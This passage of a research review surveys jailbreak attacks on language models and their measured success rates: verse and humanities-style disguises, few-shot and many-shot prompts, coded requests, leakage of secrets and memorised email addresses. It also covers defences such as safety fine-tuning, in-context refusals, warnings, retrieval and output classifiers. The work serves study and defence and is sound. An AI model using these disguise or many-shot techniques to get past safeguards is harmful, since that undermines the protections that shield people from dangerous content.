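| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 | 55.9 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | 48.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | 46.2 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | 38.2 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.1 |

Verse weakened refusals for all nine developers and all 12 kinds of harm. The rate of unsafe replies rose by about 25 percentage points for sexual content, the smallest increase, and by 45 for privacy, the largest. The word "universal" in the paper's title overstates the result, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose (0.6% against 2.3%) and GPT-5 nano stayed below 2% on both. The average increase was about fivefold. The abstract's figure of "up to 18 times higher" fits only Qwen3 Max, whose rate in prose was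 under 3%.

Three open models judged the replies, and a majority decided. All three were also among the models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. People checked a sample of 600 replies, about 1% of the total, and largely agreed with the judges. Under the study's criteria, willing engagement with a harmful request was unsafe, so a success doesn't always mean the attacker got usable instructions. Bisconti and colleagues nevertheless call their rates a probable lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that model judges tend to overcount unsafe replies. The study was a preprint that had not passed peer review when *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discussed it the following month.

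Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models resisted verse better than larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they were worse at decoding metaphors. This would fit mismatched generalisation well, and the GPT-5 family follows the pattern: attacks using the converted prompts succeeded 1.5% of the time against nano, 3.7% against mini and 6.1% against the full model. But OpenAI's open models show the reverse, with 23.3% for the 20-billion-parameter version and 8.9% for the 120-billion one. Qwen's smaller model also did worse than its larger one, and overall the developer is a much better predictor of the result than size.

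### Which part of a poem matters

A poem differs from a prose request in its rhythm, rhyme, imagery, length and vocabulary, and the verse study could not identify which of these weakens refusals. Several members of the same group investigated this in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), using one open model, Qwen3-14B. They first confirmed that the effect occurs in this model, whose unsafe replies rose from 10.4% for prose requests to 46.9% for verse.

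They then took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and changed one feature at a time. Removing the rhyme from the poems turned five of the 30 unsafe replies into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose requests turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe replies. Those seven changed because the researchers, to make the lines rhyme, had replaced words that tend to trigger a refusal, not because of the rhyme itself. The researchers also swapped vocabulary directly. Putting the openly harmful terms back into the poems led to refusals, and taking them out of the prose led to unsafe replies.

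Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the effect of verse comes from many small irregularities adding up, not from any single poetic device. Their experiment best supports a simpler explanation, that the missing trigger words matter most and verse is one way of avoiding them. Neither explanation is secure, because the experiment used 30 pairs and one model.

They also studied the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of a prompt influences the next token. A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell, almost without error, whether the prompt was a poem, but it was much worse at predicting whether the model would give an unsafe reply. A failure to register the verse therefore does not explain the unsafe replies.

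### Adding an intellectual task

Piercosma Bisconti, who led the verse study, pointed out in a May 2026 article in The Indian Express that verse is only one of many possible styles. By then his group had tested five others. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in forms such as theological debate, bureaucratic language and stream-of-consciousness memoir, and tested them on 31 models. Each prompt also set an analytical task, such as interpreting the text or settling the debate, so these disguises are both semantic and logical.

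The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 37% for the memoirs to 65% for the theological debates. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, but at 16.7% it was three times their rate on verse. OpenAI's rate was around 42%, compared with 8.7% on verse. The two studies used different sets of models and prompts, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but they suggest that a model's resistance to one disguise poorly predicts its resistance to another.

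The logical part may explain the higher rates, but the benchmark can't confirm this because it doesn't test the unusual style without the analytical task.

### What examples can add to a disguised request

Examples in the same prompt as a disguised request could help an attacker in three ways. They can teach the model how to read the disguise. They can show an assistant complying, as in any attack that uses examples. They can also set the format of the answer, so that the model's reply starts in a format where refusals are rare. These effects need different defences, but most experiments vary all three at once.

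The clearest evidence that examples can teach a model a convention comes from a task that doesn't involve refusals. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked the models to label texts after reading labelled examples. Some of the examples contained an odd word or sentence, and these always carried a label the attacker had chosen. In one arrangement of the examples, GPT-4 then gave that label to 89% of new texts containing the odd word and 97% of those containing the odd sentence, while still labelling ordinary texts with 95% accuracy. The rates for GPT-3.5 were only 30% and 22%. When the signal was a style of writing, GPT-4's rate was only 35%.

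Examples are not always the best way to teach a convention. In the arrangement where they worked worst, GPT-4 followed the odd word 11% of the time, but it did so every time once the instructions stated the rule. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found that invented codes, which could not have appeared in the training data, did not work as disguises. Examples helped GPT-4 use a code it had already seen, but it could not learn a new one from them. Models have since improved at learning from prompts, so newer ones may be able to learn invented codes. This limit hardly matters for verse, because models already know how to read poems.

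Yuan and colleagues also measured how much compliance a few examples produce by themselves. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 199 English requests about crime. It gave no unsafe replies to the plain requests, and adding three harmful examples in plain language raised the rate of unsafe replies only to 1.0%. Prompts that combined instructions about a code with three coded examples raised it to between 55% and 73%, depending on the code.

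Yuan and colleagues explain that the examples in these coded prompts both clarified the code and showed an assistant giving harmful answers. The comparison with plain examples can't separate these two effects. It also can't show that the code was necessary, because an unenciphered version of the prompt reached 70.9%. That version differed from the three plain examples mainly in its instructions, so the instructions must have had a large effect of their own.

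To separate the first two effects, researchers would need examples that use the same disguise and differ only in whether the assistant complies. Harmless coded examples would teach the code without showing harmful compliance, and coded refusals would teach it while showing the assistant refusing. Liu and colleagues came close to such a test for undisguised requests when they presented the same reckless advice either as an assistant's answers or as documents. The two effects can't be separated in the recent image attacks on GPT-5.4, because each added harmful example also gave the model more practice with the altered inputs.

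The evidence is weakest for the effect of the answer's form. In Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's tests of a text encoding, GPT-4 answered 6% of requests when told to encode only its answer, 9% when only the request was encoded, and 34% when both were. Encoding the answer thus had little effect by itself but a large one when the request was also encoded. These tests set the answer's form through instructions rather than worked examples.

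Their only attack that used examples to set the form of the answer succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 34% for an instruction to answer in the same data format without examples. The attack with examples also gave the model a pretext for writing harmful text, so the 19-point difference could come from the pretext, the examples or both. On Claude v1.3, the attack with examples never worked, while the instruction succeeded 9% of the time.

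Anil and colleagues found that a many-shot prompt needs fewer examples when combined with another jailbreak technique. Any of the three effects could be responsible.

### Secrets in the prompt

A secret in the context window differs from hazardous knowledge because even a small hint can give it away. A model can reveal a password without stating it if its reply lets the reader work it out. The reply can therefore contain the secret in disguised form even if nobody intended it to.

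*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked them to write stories and jokes. A second model then read the text and chose which of two words had been the secret. It was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a comparison by size, models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no leak, while those with 12 billion or more reached 83–84% in two model families. Short jokes leaked almost nothing. Choosing between two candidate words, as the second model did, is much easier than naming an unknown password.

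*InferPriv* (October 2026) measured a similar leak in five current models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet 5.5. The models had access to private facts about a user and wrote routine messages on the user's behalf. On average, a recipient who made one guess per message could infer a private fact 16.8 points more often than the models disclosed one directly. In one test, an instruction to protect privacy reduced direct disclosure to zero, but the recipient still inferred the fact in 21–25% of cases. A filter that searches messages for the private fact would miss these leaks.

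Both studies used ordinary writing tasks, so they show how much leaks without an attack, not what compliant examples would add. Password-guessing games such as Lakera's Gandalf, which Rao and colleagues mention, do involve hostile users, but they don't measure the effect of examples either. A win shows that someone could extract that password from that system. Players can mix rewordings, riddles, spelling tricks and examples, so a count of wins doesn't show how much each technique contributed.

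### Memorised text

In a test of memorised text, *DecodingTrust* measured the effect of examples separately. It asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the email addresses of people in a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. The test used about 3,300 pairs of names and addresses, and left out Enron's own addresses because they follow a predictable pattern. The examples were correct pairs for other people.

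The table shows how often, in percent, the models gave the right address for one of the four question wordings. In the "known domain" columns, the prompt revealed the part of the address after the @ sign. Prompts without examples stated this domain directly, while prompts with examples used addresses that had the same domain.

| Examples | GPT-3.5, known domain | GPT-4, known domain | GPT-3.5, unknown domain | GPT-4, unknown domain |
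|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 31.9 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Five examples more than doubled GPT-4's success rate when the domain was known, but barely helped when it was unknown. The examples seem to have helped mostly by providing information, because reducing refusals should have helped in both cases. They may also have reduced refusals in GPT-3.5, which often replied "unknown" or "unavailable" to this wording. With another wording, it found 5% of the addresses with no examples and 44% with five.

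It is also unclear how much of this comes from memory. Many organisations build addresses from people's names in a standard way, so a model that sees five colleagues' addresses can copy the pattern and guess a sixth it has never seen. *DecodingTrust* treats a correct address as evidence of memorisation and assumes, without confirmation from OpenAI, that the archive was in the training data. Even with the domain unknown, five examples raised GPT-4's success on the part before the @ sign from 0.1% to 20.7%, which is what guessing from a pattern would produce. Asking for the addresses of invented people at the same organisations would show how often a guess in the standard form matches the pattern, and so how much of the 48% needs no memory.

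## Whether training can remove the weakness

Developers already train models to refuse, so an obvious remedy for attacks that use worked examples is to include those attacks in the training. This could raise the intercept of the many-shot curve, so that the attack needs more examples, or flatten its slope, so that added examples have less effect or none.

The two main experiments, both of which Nina Panickssery worked on, had opposite results. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that training raised the intercept but did not change the slope. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery found that training could flatten the slope as well.

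### Training that raised only the intercept

Anil and colleagues first tested ordinary safety training, with no example attacks in the data. They tracked how the many-shot curve changed during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training made the model initially less likely to give an insult or a deceptive answer, but it did not flatten the slope. Added examples still weakened the model's refusals as fast as they had before the training.

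Reinforcement learning can change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on the most likely words, but this was not the main cause of the higher intercept. Such a shift changes the negative log-likelihood of any answer, harmful or not. The team checked for this effect on Claude 2.0 by varying the temperature, which controls the sharpness. The best temperature lowered the intercept only slightly compared with how much reinforcement learning had raised it.

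The team then added the attack to the training data. They built prompts with one to ten examples, using every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and ended each with either a harmless or a harmful request. The model was always trained to imitate a proper answer to that final request. Fine-tuning used about a billion tokens, and the test prompts contained up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, but the slope stayed largely the same.

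Reinforcement learning on the attack gave the same result. The team took a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the safety prompts in its training data with attacks of up to ten examples. The scoring system penalised harmful answers to these attacks. The outcome did not change even when attack prompts made up half of the training mix.

During fine-tuning, adding more examples of harmless answers stopped making a harmless answer more probable, because the model already gave such answers without examples. Training therefore removed the effect of examples on the behaviour it taught, but not on the behaviour it discouraged. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that instruction training mainly lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour.

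Anil and colleagues thought a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might do better, but that it would be hard to find one that didn't damage the model in other ways.

### Why a higher intercept might be enough

Developers may not need to flatten the slope to block the attack, because every model limits the length of its prompt. The number of examples an attack needs grows exponentially with the intercept, so raising the intercept far enough would require more examples than the prompt can hold.

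For instance, in the invented model used earlier to illustrate the power law, with $\alpha = 0.5$, no floor and a threshold of 1, the attack needs $C^2$ examples. If training raised $C$ from 8 to 64, the attack would need 4,096 examples instead of 64, slightly too many to fit in a window of a million tokens.

Anil and colleagues accepted that this might protect models with a bounded context window, but doubted it would last. In their tests, combining the examples with another jailbreak lowered the intercept, which reduces the number of examples needed as steeply as raising the intercept increases it. If the second technique cut the hypothetical model's $C$ from 64 to 32, the attack would need 1,024 examples, or about 280,000 tokens, which would easily fit in the window.

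The protection also depends on the context window staying the same size. A developer who enlarges it for customers with long documents gives attackers the same extra room. Keeping the window small would work, but the team considered this undesirable because it makes the model less useful.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's small open chat model, on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing either 8 to 49 answered harmful questions or 8 to 65 insulting replies. Each attack ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and they trained the model only on that final response. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve normal behaviour and in-context learning.

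They tested this training together with input sanitisation, which removes from a user's text the markers that make it look like a real conversation with the assistant. Sanitisation forces attackers to invent other speaker labels, so the test attacks used random imitation labels, as did half of the attacks in the training data.

The tests used up to 48 examples from four sources. Two of the sources had also supplied the training attacks, although the test items were new. The other two were not used in training. The next table gives the slopes. Judging from the ends of the fitted lines, each slope appears to be the change in the logarithm of the per-token negative log-likelihood each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means that adding examples still makes the harmful answer more probable.

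| Test set | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults, source used in training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002. Fine-tuning brought the slope to zero or slightly above it on three of the four sets. On the fourth, the slope was half as steep as with sanitisation alone, but still clearly negative. One might have expected the best result on this set, because its harmful questions come from the same source as the training attacks.

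Sanitisation flattened the slope on all three sets of harmful questions compared with the undefended model, but not on insults.

### How often the attack succeeded

Ackerman and Panickssery also had the model answer 100 attacks of the maximum length in each set, which was 48 examples, or 28 for the third source of harmful questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the replies were appropriate. The table shows the percentage judged inappropriate, averaged over the two judges.

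| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults, source used in training | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack at these lengths. Sanitisation alone worked just as well on harmful questions and required no training, although its slopes were worse. On insults, the model still gave inappropriate replies more than half the time with sanitisation alone.

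Sanitisation may do less for larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar labels. A more capable model might work out what the labels mean, as Claude 2.0 appeared to do in tests by Anil and colleagues, and then follow the examples.

Sanitisation works only where the provider controls the software around the model, so the provider cannot apply it once someone downloads an open model and runs it privately. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain after the download, but the new owner can undo them with more fine-tuning.

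Another method, steering the model's internal state to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant, either had no effect or disrupted the model's reading of normal prompts. Training the model on the invented assistant's harmful answers as well as the proper final response flattened the slopes very well, but Ackerman and Panickssery dropped this method as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

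### What the training cost

A model can resist example attacks by refusing too much or by ignoring examples altogether, but either would make it less useful. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for over-refusal with 200 harmless requests that look harmful and 200 requests that a model should refuse. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model, and at least as many of the harmful ones.

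The test of in-context learning used a task with no instructions. Each example paired a string of sixteen ones and zeros with the corresponding words for odd and even, and the model had to work out the rule from up to 64 pairs. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This suggests that a defence need not cause the damage to in-context learning that Anil and colleagues had feared, at least on one simple task in a small model.

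The fine-tuned model was slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which was not a significant difference. But when judges compared answers after a long, friendly conversation, they preferred the original model's answer more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

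Other training methods have had worse side effects. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues tested two methods, MTSA and MUSE, that train a model to stay safe over several turns of conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, MTSA cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE to 25.0%. With MUSE, the model also refused 28% of the harmless requests on one test, up from 9%. Both methods lowered scores on a school mathematics test by two to three points.

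Neither method was designed for many-shot attacks, and Chen and colleagues included them only for comparison with their own defence, so the results are a poor guide to the best that training can achieve. They do suggest that the low over-refusal in Ackerman and Panickssery's model came from their particular choice of data, and that developers cannot expect it from safety training in general.

### Why the two teams disagree

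Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the imitation labels in the training data. They say that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. A model that is trained on the attack only in its standard format might learn to resist it in that format but still follow the same pattern in another. Repeating the training on Claude, changing only whether the data includes these labels, would test this directly.

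The two studies also used prompts of different lengths. Anil's team trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, so their flat slopes cover only lengths the model was trained on. Length can't fully explain the different results, though, because the Anil team's curves began at one example and apparently kept their slope within the training range too.

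The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery used 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each, or no more than about 33 million tokens in total. Anil's team used up to about 30 times as many and did not flatten the slope.

The choice of model may have mattered more. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, and a shallower slope should be easier to flatten. Meta had also trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so Ackerman and Panickssery may have strengthened an existing partial defence.

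The two papers also measure the curve differently, but this probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Anil and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood of a whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery used the average per token. For answers of equal length, dividing by the number of tokens lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

It is harder to rule out that Ackerman and Panickssery's training raised the floor $K$ instead of flattening the slope. They fitted straight lines, and over a short range a curve levelling off towards a floor can look like a line with a gentle slope. Anil's team counted either change as a lasting fix, but their own training had not noticeably moved the floor.

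Together, the two experiments show that training can remove most of the effect of added examples in a small model at the prompt lengths used in training, but neither shows that this works in a large model or with much longer prompts.

### A window sixteen times larger

Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many examples it would take to jailbreak their fine-tuned model on the set of questions where its slope was still negative. Judging by the replies, jailbreaks on this set began when the negative log-likelihood per token fell to about 1.0. They expected the fine-tuned model to reach that value at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is about four times the 8,192 tokens they gave as the model's context window.

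But Llama 3.1 8B accepts much longer prompts. Kim and colleagues ran it with about 128,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues attacked it with up to 256 examples. The limit of 8,192 tokens was therefore specific to the experiment. The projected failure at 32,000 tokens would use only a quarter of the model's window, so the model's real limit would not prevent it.

The projection is also very uncertain. The slope for this set is −0.011 ± 0.002, and extending the fitted line across that range of slopes puts the failure anywhere from about 200 to about 2,000 examples. The threshold of 1.0 is only a rough marker of failure, since the original model with sanitisation had already fallen slightly below it at 48 examples, when 99% of its replies were still appropriate.

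Ackerman and Panickssery recognised that the slope might steepen in longer prompts. They thought this unlikely because the curves in Anil's study kept the same slope into the hundreds of examples. But those curves came from models without this kind of fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence of how a fine-tuned model behaves on prompts longer than those it was trained on. Testing the fine-tuned model with several hundred examples would show whether the slope steepens. If it does, Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might be enough to fix it.

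### Meta's claim for Llama 3

According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company countered the attack before releasing its models by including examples of safe behaviour after demonstrations of unsafe behaviour in the fine-tuning data. Meta says this greatly reduced harmful answers, "effectively neutralizing" even attacks with 256 examples, with little or no effect on over-refusal and most measures of helpfulness.

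Meta's test placed a request after an invented chat history of unsafe exchanges unrelated to it. If those exchanges were all on one topic, the mismatch may have made the test easier to pass, since Anil's team found that mismatched examples generally worked only when they were varied. The published comparison covers the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and two unnamed competitors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the results, since the benchmarks are internal. Meta had no set of harmless look-alike requests for the many-shot test, so it did not measure over-refusal there. The results are rates of harmful answers, which can't show whether the training flattened the slope or only raised the intercept.

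Outside tests of the smaller models do not support so strong a claim. In experiments by Ackerman and Panickssery and by Chen and colleagues, many-shot attacks often succeeded against the undefended 8-billion-parameter model. Chen's team also tracked the model's internal state as it processed one fixed harmful request after 1 to 16 harmful examples. With one example, the state resembled those for other harmful requests. Despite Meta's training, it shifted step by step as examples were added, and after 16 it was on the side of the harmless requests.

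Model size may explain part of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion one to become comparably safe. The safety training that worked for the 405-billion model may therefore have been too little for the 8-billion one.

Kim and colleagues' results are more favorable to Meta, but only in part. With an ordinary instruction, both Llama 3.1 models rarely complied after up to 256 harmful examples, but the larger one answered most requests after 512, twice the number in Meta's claim. That failure does not necessarily reflect a gap in Meta's training, because one of the Qwen models also failed at 512. Kim's team also found the Llama models highly vulnerable to a hostile instruction followed by many copies of a single harmless exchange, which the training data Meta describes would not have covered.

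Meta's testers found that once they had led a model by small steps into producing harmful text, it could have difficulty recovering. They expected to see this more often as context windows grew. The model's own harmful answers are by then part of the prompt, much like the invented answers in a few-shot or many-shot attack.

### More reasoning instead of more training

OpenAI tested a different approach in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The researchers varied how much computing its o1-preview and o1-mini models could spend working through a problem in writing before answering. The attacks included many-shot prompts, as reported in The Decoder's *"Nerd sniping" and "think less" attacks emerge as AI models get more time to reason*. More reasoning generally made the models more robust, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero, but there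 were important exceptions.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reports that its models had not been trained against attacks on the tasks in the study. The improvement therefore came from extra computation while answering, and the study doesn't show what targeted training would have added. It also cites earlier research in which models given more computing in their initial training tended to do worse on jailbreak tests. If that pattern holds, developers can't expect the weakness to disappear as models grow.

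OpenAI's later training had not made its models indifferent to examples either, since added examples still strengthened the 2026 image attacks on GPT-5.4.

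## Defences around the model

A developer can also defend a model without changing its weights, by adding text to the prompt, checking the model's inputs and outputs, or restricting what users may send. Businesses that rent a model through an API often can't retrain it, so these are their only options.

### Safe examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues proposed In-Context Defense, which places a few examples of harmful requests and their refusals before the user's text. They took the requests from AdvBench and collected the refusals by giving Vicuna the requests without any attack.

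The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of two kinds of attack. In a transferred-suffix attack, the attacker adds a string of characters found by a search on other models. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request across 20 rounds.

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix, no defence | 60 | 21 | 35 | 1 |
| Transferred suffix, two safe examples | 4 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
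| PAIR, no defence | 59 | 26 | 43 | 20 |
| PAIR, two safe examples | 48 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

On Vicuna, the safe examples nearly stopped the suffix attacks but had little effect on PAIR. Adding a suffix leaves the aim of the request in plain words, as in the safe examples, whereas PAIR changes the wording. This difference can't fully explain the result, because the same defence nearly stopped both attacks on Llama 2.

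The defence was less effective against an attacker who had the model's weights and searched for a suffix while the safe examples were already in the prompt. Such attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average across the three open models, compared with 65% without a defence.

Wei and colleagues also set their defence against their own example attack on Vicuna, with these success rates in percent.

| Safe examples | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
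|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 56 |

Two refusals were enough against one harmful example, but attacks with ten harmful examples still succeeded more than half the time. Against ten, the first refusal divided the odds of success by almost five and the second by only 1.1, although the mixture theory gives equally informative examples equal weight. An operator therefore can't assume that a few more refusals would be enough against ten harmful examples.

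In these prompts, the safe examples came first and the attacker's examples followed, as they would in a real product. Wei and colleagues suggest that an operator could put the safe examples after the conversation instead. Dai and Patel found that later examples have more influence, which gives some reason to expect this to work better.

Adding two safe examples to the prompt increased Vicuna's running time by 2% and GPT-4's by less than 1%. Scores on MT-Bench and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, changed little. But neither benchmark focuses on harmless requests that look harmful, so the results don't show whether the refusals in the prompt make a model more likely to refuse them.

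### Warnings around the user's text

Anil and colleagues tried safe examples against much longer attacks on Claude 2.0. They put 20 harmful questions, each followed by Claude's own refusal, in front of prompts containing between 8 and 205 harmful examples. They compared this with a warning placed around the user's text. Before the text, they added a paragraph telling the model that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model was free to refuse. After the text, they added a one-sentence reminder.

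When an attack used 205 harmful examples, adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while adding warnings cut it to 2%. The difference was similar for shorter attacks. More refusals might have helped, but Anil and colleagues consider a defence impractical if it must grow with the attack.

The paper's main text describes this as a test on deceptive requests, while its appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right. In the team's main results, 205 examples succeeded on 73% of deceptive requests but averaged 59% over the four categories, much closer to the 61% in this test.

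The warning is easy to add and cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, but Anil and colleagues did not measure how it affects legitimate use, and they say that future work should. Suppose a forum's moderators teach a model to spot abuse by giving it a hundred abusive messages with the correct labels. Their prompt looks much like an attack, and a model warned about tricks might refuse to continue. The test also covered only one model and no attacker who knew about the warning. It did not compare the warning's two parts, so the reminder at the end may account for most of the reduction simply because it came last in the prompt.

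### Safe examples that match the attack

A fixed set of refusals may not resemble the attack that arrives. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, proposed choosing the refusals afresh for each request. (This is Taiye Chen, not the Kejia Chen whose team attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Wei is Zeming Wei, who also led the work on In-Context Defense.)

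Their system starts with a store of 50,000 harmful requests and matching refusals. A separate model converts each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. When a user sends a prompt, the system converts it in the same way, finds the closest stored requests (four in most tests), and adds them and their refusals to the prompt. When the operator discovers a new attack, the system applies it to some harmful requests, pairs the results with refusals and adds them to the store. For two of the three new attacks in the study, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the system to retrieve examples of that attack almost every time.

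Taiye Chen's team tested the method against an attack with 50 harmful examples. The table gives success rates in percent on three small open models. The warning was self-reminder, a published method that asks the model to answer responsibly.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 32.8 | 69.0 | 45.4 |
| Warning | 9.8 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 21.3 |
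| Fixed safe examples | 14.5 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Retrieved safe examples | 0.5 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 |

Retrieval worked best on every model. The warning did no better than fixed safe examples, although it had done far better in an earlier study on Claude 2.0. The two studies used different wordings as well as different models, but an operator still can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

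The system also tells the model to answer safely and ethically, so some of the defence's effect may come from that instruction rather than from the retrieved examples. An attack with 50 examples is also short for a many-shot attack. A prompt with several hundred exchanges on many subjects would still become a single list of numbers, which might not closely match any stored request.

The method also helped against new attacks. With 100 examples of an attack in the store, the average success rate fell from 13% to zero for harmful requests translated into another language, from 58% to 10% for automatically rewritten ones, and from 53% to 20% for requests for the model to change its own rules. Fixed refusals had lowered the success rate of this last attack only to 41%.

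Retrieving examples takes more memory and computing time than using fixed ones. With four retrieved examples, memory use nearly doubled, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, because the retrieval model also takes up memory. Running time on a knowledge test rose by two-thirds. Average scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. On programming, Llama's score fell from 61.6% to 57.3%, while Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. But the defence also puts four refusals before every harmless question, and these tests don't measure how often that leads a model to refuse to answer one.

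*Rapid Response* (2024) describes another way to learn from a few observed attacks. Its best-known version trains a guard, a separate model that screens requests. Because a handful of attacks is too little training data, a language model first generates many variations on them. The retrained guard substantially reduced the success of other attacks as well as those like the ones observed, but it refused modestly more harmless queries. Taiye Chen and colleagues object that repeated fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model lose earlier abilities. That loss would matter less in a guard than in the main model, but a guard could still lose the ability to recognise older attacks.

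Both methods protect a product only after someone has noticed an attack. They help against attacks that spread publicly, because the operator can learn from the first cases, but do little against an attacker who keeps a new technique private.

### Classifiers on the input and output

A classifier is a model that reads text and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the conversation. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests.

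Anthropic built classifiers to detect content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained them. The team first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then generated requests and answers of both kinds. The team translated and paraphrased this material and added known jailbreak techniques, including long prompts, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the content however it was expressed.

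One classifier reads the user's input. A second reads only the model's output and predicts at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. It can stop an answer partway through, so the user can see the text as the model generates it.

Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates. An output-only classifier has an advantage against this attack because its input excludes the invented dialogues. A few hundred examples may cause the main model to comply, but the classifier evaluates the resulting answer as it would any other.

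To test an early version, the team invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,200 to 7,400). The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary reflects the low end of this range. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, although participants did extract some harmful information.

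Sharma and colleagues traced one seemingly successful jailbreak to a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The early version refused far more often than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers for chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the early version, so the results don't apply to the version with the low refusal rate.

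The classifiers also block only what their constitution covers. Blocking insults, deception and the disclosure of email addresses, all of which appear in earlier experiments on attacks that use worked examples, would require different rules and new training data.

### Why reading the output helps against disguises

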